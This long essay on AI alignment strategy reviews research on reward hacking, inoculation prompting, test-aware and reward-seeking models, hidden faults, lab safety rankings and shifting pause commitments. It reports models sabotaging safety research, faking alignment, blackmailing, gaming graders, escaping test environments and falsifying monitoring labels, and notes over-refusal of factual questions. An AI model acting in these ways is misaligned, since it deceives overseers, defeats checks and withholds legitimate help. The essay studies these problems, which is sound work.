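None of these methods ensures that the lab rewards the right behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues say that their method would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks encouraged cheating. In this kind of cheating, called reward hacking, a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, it may make a faulty program pass its tests.

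In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment in which they let models learn to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning. The models also began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned, although nobody had rewarded them for this. A likely explanation is that models learn from pretraining to associate cheating with bad character in general, so a model rewarded for cheating takes on the rest of that character.

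The researchers found a surprisingly simple remedy, called inoculation prompting. During training, they told the model that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. The model still cheated, but cheating no longer implied that it was dishonest. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that this reduced the wider misalignment by 75 to 90%, and that Anthropic began to use the method in training Claude.

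Outside evidence is mixed. A team at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result on other models and found no measurable benefit from the prompt. Jose and Stastny (2026) did find one in *Shallow Beliefs*. They gave Meta's openly available Llama-3.3-70B 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. In five training runs without the special prompt, the models learned to cheat and also misbehaved elsewhere. In five runs with it, they cheated just as much but otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. Repairing the tests, the simplest form of accurate reinforcement, also worked. But a lab can repair only the flaws it finds, so the prompt is useful for those it misses.

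Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model the same idea in advance, through 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find faults. The documents appeared to work, as the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debate and approved of its own cheating. But after it had learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than untreated models. Its training runs had combined misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the untreated ones. A lab that judged the method by asking the model about its beliefs would have adopted something that made misalignment worse.

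### Faults that training hides

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried the standard fix, more safety training in conversation, on a model that had learned to cheat. Afterwards the model behaved well in conversational tests, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained when it worked as an agent.

Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern with different faults. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of harmless conversations and ones in which the assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. Training on the insecure code alone makes these models give harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming. With the mixture, at most about 2% of answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. But when the researchers asked for answers formatted like code, models trained on a mixture with only 20% insecure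 code gave misaligned answers 22% of the time for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4.1.

Further training on 10,000 harmless conversations worked better. It brought GPT-4o's rate close to zero on ordinary questions and to 0.41% with the code layout, which is about ten times the rate without the layout but still low.

Inoculation prompting can leave a hidden fault as well. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. When the same prompt appeared again, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time. The rate was 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written the false answers itself, as a model does in reinforcement learning. In another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, adding written reasoning to the training data helped cut the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Anthropic's training of Claude includes both self-written answers and written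 reasoning, which may be why the prompt worked so well there. But Dubiński and colleagues ran no reinforcement learning, so their experiments can't establish how much of the fault remains in a commercial model.

The measures are still useful, since they usually reduce misbehaviour even when the cue is present. But a lab that runs only standard tests will overestimate how much of the fault it has removed. To find the rest, it has to know what went into the training data and test the model in situations that resemble that data.

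Labs can also hide a fault from themselves by accident. Models trained to reason write out a chain of thought before they answer, and supervisors can read it for signs of bad intentions. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to write innocent reasoning and misbehave anyway. Labs can guard against this with little effort by not scoring the reasoning. OpenAI accepted this precaution in principle but still scored some reasoning by mistake. It investigated and concluded that the error was unlikely to have made the models much harder to monitor. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

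### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave well because it has inferred what its graders reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and trained two copies of each on opposite sets of invented documents. In one set, graders rewarded finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

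The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that required a restricted tool, and had them promise a supervisor not to use it. A model that cared about keeping promises would behave the same whatever graders wanted. In the early version of o3, the two copies differed only slightly. In the late version, their honesty depended much more on what they believed the grader rewarded. To check the method, the researchers tried it on a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. On a question of coding style, the gap between that model's two copies was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

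This weakens the evidence from nearly every alignment test, because a model that optimizes for its grade will answer honestly when it predicts that the test measures honesty. The o3 versions had received no safety training, so the result doesn't show that released models behave this way, but it does show that the kind of training labs are expanding fastest pushes models in that direction. Højmark and colleagues also cite the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of that model's internal activity found signs that it was reasoning about its grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes.

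Reading a model's reasoning for remarks about tests is only a partial check on whether it knows it is being tested. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), which treats test awareness as a standing problem for tests of scheming, counted such remarks in several models. An ordinary model and a comparison model remarked on a possible test in 6 to 23% of episodes. The model organism, which researchers deliberately gave the fault they wanted to study, did so in at most 1%. It may not have noticed the test, or it may have noticed and not written it down.

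More realistic tests make it harder for a model to notice that it is being tested. OpenAI builds one test of deception from real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and Anthropic has revised Petri, its automated auditing tool, to make the scenarios more convincing. This work is slow and has no obvious commercial reward. People outside the lab can't easily tell whether a good score came from a better model or an easier test.

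### Putting up bumpers

If every test can miss something, a lab can use several and correct the model whenever one of them finds a fault. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) describes one way to do this. The lab fine-tunes a model and audits it at several stages with different methods, such as looking inside the network and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If an audit finds a warning sign, researchers look for the cause, go back to a point in training before it took effect, change the training and try again. They repeat this until the signs stop, and continue to monitor the model after release. If the same failure keeps returning, they change the plan and explain why alignment looks so difficult.

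Tests of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 revealed reward hacking in programming tasks, and Anthropic partly corrected it by adjusting the training. Later work on blackmail followed the same pattern. Researchers found the behaviour, traced it to safety training that did not include tool use, changed the training, and evaluated the changes with tests they had kept separate.

This is a plan for getting a model that is aligned enough, without proof that it is safe or a deep understanding of alignment, because Anthropic doubts that either will be possible in time. The plan relies on the hope that the warning signs will stop after a fairly small number of rounds, and that a model which no longer shows them is very likely to be aligned.

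The second hope depends on the tests and on how hard alignment is. Suppose each training attempt has a 50% chance of producing an aligned model, aligned models always pass, and a test misses 30% of misaligned ones. If the lab retrains until a model passes, that model has a 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3), or 77%, chance of being aligned. Three tests that err independently would together miss only 2.7% of misaligned models, which raises the chance to 97%. If only one attempt in ten produces an aligned model, the chances are 27% with one test and 80% with three. With these invented numbers, the two extra tests raise the chance by 20 percentage points when alignment is fairly easy and by more than 50 when it is harder.

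The gain disappears if all three tests miss the same models. It also shrinks if retraining removes what the tests detect without fixing the cause. If each attempt has an even chance of producing an aligned model, and the tests have come to miss 80% of misaligned models, a model that passes has only a 56% chance of being aligned. Anthropic accepts that every round of testing and retraining puts some pressure on the tests in this way. It thinks a lab with excellent versions of all the tests might repeat the process thousands of times without making them unreliable. With two or three tests and some bad luck, a handful of rounds could make them unreliable.

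Google DeepMind's plan has much in common with this one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) begins with amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work they could not assess alone. For example, two copies of a model might show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. Robust training then searches for situations where the model still fails and adds them to its training. A separate set of safeguards is meant to limit the harm if the model is misaligned anyway. Like Karnofsky, Shah and colleagues warn against training on the output of a monitor.

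The two labs differ most clearly in how they propose to justify their confidence. Shah and colleagues want a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and they want a separate team to attack its assumptions. The easiest argument to make is that a model could not cause severe harm even if it tried, but they expected that argument to stop working soon. Arguing that supervisors would catch dangerous behaviour, or that training gave the model the right goals, requires evidence that is much harder to collect. They think an argument based on fully understanding how the model works is still far off, and they call the whole approach a research agenda with many open problems.

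### From today's models to human-level researchers

Shah and colleagues and Anthropic both expect that what works on one generation of models will mostly work on the next. Shah and colleagues assume that capabilities will not jump suddenly as labs add computing power and research, which would give developers a chance to find flaws in their methods before the stakes become extreme. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time. Anthropic limits its plan to models of about human-expert level and expects it to start failing beyond that, as models become better than their examiners at reasoning about tests.

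Karnofsky's argument could hold even if basic measures fail far above human level, but the experiments don't quite reach human level either. Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and their tests involve obvious wrongs, such as blackmail, that a judge can easily recognise. An AI doing alignment research could do harm less obviously, such as by favouring a weak method or overstating a doubtful result. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that its audits could catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly, but it is unclear how well they would detect subtle sabotage. In July it published four cases in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used to monitor AI, or coached whistleblowers. By then labs had been working on such failures for more than a year.

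## Whether labs differ in attention to alignment, and whether the difference lasts

Finding and fixing faults like these takes money, computing power and time. Two labs that know the same methods can still use them very differently if one is willing to give up more for safety.

A lab's attentiveness to alignment is the most it would give up, in money, computing power and time, for a given reduction in the chance that its AI is misaligned. Lab A is more attentive than Lab B if it would give up more for the same reduction. Work that customers would pay for anyway doesn't show which lab is more attentive. The difference shows in how much a lab puts into testing for faults that no customer would notice, and in how it responds to a warning sign that appears a month before a rival's release.

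A lab's attentiveness to alignment depends on what its leaders believe as well as what they value. A chief executive who would sacrifice anything to prevent an AI takeover, but who thinks one is impossible, will give up nothing to prevent it. For the purposes of Karnofsky's argument, that executive's lab is as inattentive as one whose leaders don't care about a takeover.

A lab can easily seem more attentive to alignment than it is. Its leaders may speak often about the dangers of AI and still release a model early. Its staff may want to do good, but if none of them can delay a release, their intentions have little effect on what the lab gives up for alignment. A well-behaved model is also weak evidence of attentiveness, since its behaviour may be due to skilled researchers or to customers who wanted it to behave well.

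Competence is the hardest to separate from attentiveness, because a lab can care more and still do worse. Suppose Lab A's audits miss 30% of misaligned models, but it retrains until a model passes. Lab B's audits miss only 10%, but it retrains at most twice and releases the third model even if it fails. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, Lab B releases an aligned model 83% of the time and Lab A only 77%. If one attempt in ten does, Lab A does slightly better, at 27% to 25%, because Lab B then more often uses up its retries and releases a model it knows has failed.

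So the less attentive lab can be the safer one, at least while alignment is fairly easy. The premise that labs differ in attentiveness supports Karnofsky's conclusion only if the labs are about equally skilled. But skill spreads more easily than attentiveness. Lab A could adopt Lab B's audits if Lab B published them, but Lab B's managers would have to accept longer delays to match Lab A's patience.

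### Grading the companies

The broadest comparison of labs is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, so it has its own point of view. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from published documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey that five companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains covering 37 indicators. The overall score is the average across domains, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

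| Company | Overall score | Existential safety | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | D+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | D+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | D | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | F | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

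The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is about six times the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. On this evidence, it could matter a good deal whether a top-three or a bottom-three lab builds human-level AI first, but it could matter much less which of the top three does.

The existential safety domain comes closest to measuring attention to alignment. It covers a company's strategy for avoiding catastrophe, its monitoring and control of its own models, its technical safety research and its support for outside researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI have the same grade in this domain. Anthropic's overall lead comes mostly from its governance, its record on current harms and the amount of information it publishes. Strength in these areas may accompany attention to alignment, but some of the indicators, such as watermarking and user privacy, have little to do with it.

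The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report, and that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. A lab that did excellent work in secret would get bad grades. The experts also chose their own weights for the indicators, and not every expert graded every domain. A 0.38-point difference between two companies could easily come from these choices.

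Anthropic also ranked first in the previous edition, published in December 2025, but other companies' ranks changed over the next seven months or so. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and, for the first time, did not return the survey. If a company's rank can change that much so quickly, a ranking from 2026 is a poor guide to who will be careful when human-level AI is close.

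The grades are also low in absolute terms, so a company can lead the table and still not be safe. In November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety described Anthropic as "not a safe AI company". If even the best lab is near the flat bottom of the logistic curve, the differences between the companies matter little.

### Testing the models

Another way to compare labs is to run the same tests on all their models. The Index uses four sets of public benchmarks, including two from Stanford University, as part of its current harms domain. Alibaba's model did better on them than the reviewers expected, and both Alibaba and Z.ai got higher grades than Meta in that domain, even though Meta has published a safety framework and neither Chinese company has. A company can evidently train a model to do well on safety benchmarks without taking much interest in catastrophic risk.

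In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own alignment tests on the other's released models. Anthropic found OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at least as well aligned overall as its own models, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI's own reasoning models declined less often and made more mistakes.

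OpenAI trained both o3 and GPT-4o, so the gap between them can't be due to one company being more attentive than another. It probably has more to do with how OpenAI trained each model. The results on factual accuracy are also hard to interpret, because declining to answer is cautious but unhelpful, and a lab might favor either caution or helpfulness for commercial reasons.

Comparing companies' models on a single test designed by one of them is fairer than comparing each company's report on itself. Anthropic designed such a test for the audits it published in July 2026. But the designer knows best which faults the test is meant to find, and has had the best chance to remove them from its own models. The results are even harder to interpret when models recognise that they are being tested.

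The sacrifices a lab makes for safety are better evidence of its attention to alignment than any of these scores. Until 2026, the most prominent promise of such a sacrifice was Anthropic's commitment to pause.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind. The company promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. More capable models required higher tiers of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic would have to stop if a model was going to reach a capability level before the safeguards for it were ready.

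The promise always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, points out that a footnote in the original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a rival's recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened this exception in the second version, so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection.

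For a time the Responsible Scaling Policy made Anthropic do more. In May 2025 the company activated the policy's third tier, which is mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had to build filters that check what users ask and what the model answers, and get many departments to accept the trouble the filters caused. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal account of the policy's history, credits it with a resistance to misuse that Anthropic would not otherwise have achieved.

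That same month Anthropic narrowed the security standard for this tier so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The company said that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users, and that few employees could steal a model. That may be right, but Anthropic both set the standard and decided whether it had met it, and it lowered the standard around the time it had to comply.

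On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy and dropped the commitment to pause. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), justifies the change by pointing to a collective action problem. It argues that the total risk depends on every developer, so if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

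Anthropic (2026) described three difficulties that had made the old policy unworkable. First, its tests could no longer show that a model's risk was low, but they could not show that it was high either. Even a long laboratory trial on biological risk was inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Second, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, so a warning from Anthropic was unlikely to lead to rules for all developers. Third, one company might be unable to implement the safeguards for the higher tiers alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security against attacks by the most capable states was not currently achievable and would probably need government help.

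Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 to work on the policy, pushed for the change for about a year and led the rewriting. He gave one reason more bluntly than the company's announcement did. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to have the required security ready by then without something like a pause, possibly for years. He therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models had not reached the thresholds. He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the temptation.

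Strict promises have a drawback. If admitting a danger obliges a company to stop work, its staff have a strong reason not to find the danger. But the pressure Anthropic felt to find that it didn't have to pause also shows how much its attentiveness was already weakening, because a company willing to pause would have felt less pressure.

Karnofsky generally thinks companies should get the most safety they can for each unit of "business pain", and that rigid rules can waste effort or turn colleagues against safety. He also predicts that no leading AI company will unilaterally slow down much because of a policy like this one. If he is right, labs hardly differ in their willingness to make the largest sacrifice, slowing down, and the difference between them has to come from less burdensome measures. His prediction is somewhat credible despite his interests, because it is unflattering to his own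 employer.

### What Anthropic still promises

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and agreed to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also publishes a list of safety goals, which it calls public targets and not hard commitments. By late May it had revised the policy three more times, according to its list of versions.

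Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases, depending on its competitors. The promises cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

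None of these conditions requires Anthropic to delay when it is level with one careless rival. Yet whether the careful lab is really careful would matter most in that race. Anthropic could still choose to stop, but outsiders could not hold it to that because it has not committed to it.

As Williams and Freund describe the reversal, Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards that it could weaken if others did not follow, and now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, because a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and removing that option makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They became more favourable after studying it, partly because they had never thought a pause likely, and concluded that honesty about constraints is better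 than a promise the company won't keep. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals and grades its own progress.

Others had taken the promise more literally. In the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post, one commenter recalled that Anthropic employees had presented the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. According to a LessWrong copy of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Yudkowsky, who wrote the dialogue about the logistic success curve, responded that he had never trusted it at all. A reader there asked for evidence that he had called the policy empty in advance.

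If Yudkowsky was right, the change in 2026 corrected outsiders' beliefs about how attentive Anthropic had been, without making the company less attentive. But breaking a public promise is embarrassing, which can lead a company to keep one it would otherwise break. Removing the promise therefore probably did make Anthropic less willing to delay, though perhaps not by much.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

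OpenAI had given itself a similar exception ten months earlier in its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025), it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions make the exception narrower than a simple right to follow competitors, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), AI Lab Watch, a critic of the companies' safety practices, judged the new framework clearly better than the old one but not much of a commitment.

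Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework since May 2024. The latest, in April 2026, added a lower set of capability levels, which the company says will help it notice less extreme risks sooner. The Future of Life Institute urges the company to reverse its "backsliding" on pause commitments and finds it unclear which internal body could halt a release that executives wanted. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), an outside review, found the update an improvement overall but its governance section thin.

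The Index's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow down without regulation. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced competitors in several countries stopped at the same time under rules that everyone could verify.

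Then OpenAI did slow down. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in the summer of 2026 that models had left their test environments and entered other organisations' systems. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached its critical threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning remained on hold pending more evidence of alignment. It had also extended its monitoring of models in training, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

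These are large sacrifices for a company in a close race. They count against any simple ranking of labs, since OpenAI ranks below Anthropic in the Index, and against the prediction that companies won't slow down alone. But two weeks is a short pause, and OpenAI acted after an incident that had already damaged its reputation. A month before, it had dissolved the team responsible for its Preparedness Framework, a step it described as streamlining ahead of a possible stock market listing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's apparent attentiveness changed within about a month, so it is probably not a fixed trait.

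Competitive pressure can make every lab less careful without eliminating the difference between them. In the middling case of the earlier table, Lab A's chance of success was 46 points above Lab B's. If competition lowers both labs' care by one unit, the chances fall to 50% and 12%, and the gap is still 38 points. If it lowers only Lab A's care by one unit, the gap shrinks to 23 points. The retreat from pause commitments looks more like the second case, because a lab that never meant to pause had nothing to give up. In many other areas, such as the time labs spend on audits, outsiders don't know which case applies.

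### How care wears away inside a company

A lab can also become less careful without anyone deciding that it should. A lab that plans to use each AI system to help align the next has to ask at every step whether the next system is safe to run, and be ready to stop for a long time if it isn't. It's hard for a large organisation to stay ready to stop.

A pause leaves hundreds of people without their usual work. Some will worry about their jobs, and others may leave for a rival that is still training models, taking what they know with them. Managers can foresee this, so they have reason to put off discussing a pause and to read an ambiguous warning sign as harmless. A lab therefore needs its staff, as well as its leaders, to take the danger seriously. Engineers and product teams who don't will treat safety rules as obstacles and look for ways to follow the wording without serving the purpose.

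Biological laboratories have the same problem, although their staff know that a mistake could infect them. Stricter containment slows the work, so a laboratory's leaders have a reason to argue for the least strict category they can defend. Staff who have handled dangerous viruses for months without an accident may start putting off filter changes. An AI lab has even less to keep it alert, because it may not notice its mistakes for a long time.

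A lab's attention to alignment can weaken as it grows. A small company can choose people who care about safety, but one that hires thousands of engineers to serve customers will hire many who don't. If its managers tell everyone that speed and safety are both the top priority, employees can use either one as an excuse to neglect the other. A lab that was more attentive than its rivals when it had 200 employees may therefore have lost much of that advantage by the time it builds human-level AI.

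Good habits are also slow to acquire, which helps an attentive lab keep its advantage. Some organisations, such as nuclear power stations and aircraft carriers, run dangerous, complicated operations with very few accidents. American hospitals have tried to learn from them, and Genesis Health System, which serves five hospitals in Iowa, reported a lower rate of serious errors after about eight years of changing its management and culture. A careless AI lab that became worried a year before human-level AI could buy computers and hire researchers, but it would have little time to build such habits.

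### Levels of buy-in

A lab's attention to alignment can shrink under pressure, so it helps to know how little might remain. *Ten people on the inside* (2025), by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, describes several levels of support for reducing the risk of misalignment.

At the most cautious level, the developer demands a structured argument for safety, called a safety case, which Shah and colleagues also recommend. Shlegeris usually takes this to mean an argument that the company's AI systems have less than a 1% chance of escaping in their first year of use, and less than a 5% chance even if they try hard to defeat the safeguards. He thinks developers probably won't hold themselves to this standard, because competition is too strong.

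A reasonable developer in a great hurry ranks below it. Such a company would like to be careful but can't carry out its precautions thoroughly or resolve every doubt in favor of safety. An unreasonable developer in a hurry is worse, because it is bad at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them. Shlegeris also imagines a war for survival in which the developer would consider an AI takeover and defeat by its enemy equally bad, and would accept far greater risks.

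Shlegeris pays most attention to one version of the unreasonable developer, a company where just ten employees are really worried about misalignment. The company talks about the risks of AI in general terms but doesn't take misalignment seriously. The ten have few allies, so they can do only what takes few resources and causes colleagues almost no inconvenience. Shlegeris sometimes imagines them with 3% of the company's computing power. He thinks they could still reduce the risk substantially, and that ten such people are much better than none.

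Several readers of his post thought this too hopeful. One argued that people can do almost nothing useful at a large company without making somebody's work harder, and guessed that the ten worried people would get about 0.3% of the computing power. If that is right, care drops steeply near the bottom of the scale, and a lab with ten such people may be little safer than one with none.

In a close race between two labs, probably neither would demand a full safety case. The attentive lab might be at the level of a reasonable developer in a hurry, while its rival is at the level of ten people whom management tolerates. That is still a large difference, and it could exist even if both companies had refused to pause. One participant in the same discussion thought Anthropic already had many staff who would try to put reasonable safety measures in place, so one more would add less there than at a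 company with very few. People who leave a careless lab for a more careful one would widen the difference.

### Common rules

Laws can narrow the gap by making less attentive labs do things they would not have chosen to do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the Index as a sign that the companies' voluntary system was weakening before governments had a lasting replacement. But some American states had begun to build one, based largely on the companies' own practices.

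California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue, so a lab that complies will do so more to protect its reputation than to avoid the penalty.

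These laws mostly regulate disclosure. A company must write down how it manages catastrophic risk, but the plan can be modest. To meet such requirements in California and the European Union, OpenAI published a separate governance framework in May 2026, which covers risks including loss of control. Readers can now compare it with other companies' frameworks, and even an inattentive lab must now have one. However, the laws do not require a lab to retrain a model that has failed an audit or to spend three months looking for the cause.

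Illinois goes further. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An outside auditor makes it harder for a company to exaggerate its precautions. But the audits don't start until 2028, and a lab could build human-level AI before then.

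A faster route opened in December 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The agreement grew out of voluntary commitments, so its effect will depend on how demanding the standards are and whether the auditors can report problems. Even a weak version should help, most of all at companies that had no serious safety team.

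Karnofsky has observed that lawmakers find it much easier to require something that AI companies already do than something none of them has tried. An attentive lab can therefore raise its rivals' standards by showing that a precaution is practical, even if it isn't first to human-level AI. Each precaution that becomes law also removes a difference between the labs. But American federal and state rules reach some companies more easily than others. The six companies in the December agreement are all American, so it leaves out DeepSeek and Mistral, which have the lowest scores in the Index.

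## What a careful lab could do with a lead

Many precautions, such as tracing a fault and retraining the model, are slow. A lab that is several months ahead can take them and still be first, but a lab that is level with its rivals falls behind while it takes them. Laws and agreements can make a careless lab take more precautions, but they don't yet give any lab more time.

The first lab's lead is the time it has before a rival matches its capability. The lab could use that time for safety by slowing the work that makes its systems more powerful. If a careful lab would do this and a careless one wouldn't, it could matter which is first even if their systems were equally well aligned to begin with.

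Karnofsky wrote in his *Playbook* that a lead of several months could allow "huge amounts of automated alignment research" by the first human-level systems, as well as research into how dangerous such systems are. He didn't describe how a lab would organise this. A fuller account accompanies *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project. The project is a research non-profit directed by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee.

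The scenario recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) from 2030 to 2040. It also describes possible futures without such a deal, in which labs race at nearly full speed (Plan D) or the leading lab spends part of its lead on safety (Plan C).

Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen set out in rough research notes what a company should do under Plan C. They assume that a responsible company is between one and twelve months ahead, and that its leaders would make large sacrifices to reduce the risk of takeover, such as slowing down for several months. But they assume these leaders lean towards carrying on, and would take a large risk of takeover to improve their chances of winning.

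### From preparation to a pause

The plan starts before the lab has a human-level system, when the lab builds its tests and begins lines of research that AI systems can later continue. Karnofsky had more hope of automating a line of alignment research if people had already done a lot of work on it. The same lead might therefore produce much more safety at a lab that has already invested in alignment.

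Once AI makes AI research labour about three times as productive, a system that schemes against the lab could do serious harm, but AI systems are also very useful for safety work. Greenblatt and Larsen think the lab should keep making its systems more capable for a while, supervising them closely and learning how to get good safety research out of them.

A careful lab would normally pause once its AI systems are just capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research, if they were also aligned enough to be trusted with it. *What Is AI 2040?*, by the consultant Ryuta Hamamoto (2026), recounts the scenario's version of a race, in which research on AI software runs at 5 times today's speed when AI can first automate coding and at 25 times within a few months. A lab that pauses for a month at the higher speed gives up about two years of progress at today's pace. If alignment research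 has sped up equally, that month produces about two years of alignment research, compared with five months of it at the lower speed.

Pausing late is dangerous because the lab first has to build and run more capable systems that it has no good reason to trust. Greenblatt and Larsen accept some of that danger to have more time at the end. They would pause earlier if the lab could no longer control its systems, or if it had an unusually large lead. An early slowdown may also shrink the lead only a little if rivals advance mainly by stealing the leader's models and methods, because they would slow down too.

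Christiano, who proposed the basin of attraction described earlier, thinks the slowdown should probably start immediately. In a lecture series published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argues for slowing down until developers and governments have the security and risk management they need to slow down later, when it matters most. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. If he is right, a lab that plans to be cautious only in the last few months may be unable to stop when it wants to.

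### What the copies would do

During the pause, the lab sets many copies of its system to work on alignment research. It can run as many as its computers allow, including the computers freed from capability research. Karnofsky thought that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could make good use of a huge number of automated researchers. Copies could also compare ways of training a model. Kutasov and colleagues found that leaving out a single rewriting step ruined one of their methods, and the copies could test hundreds of such details.

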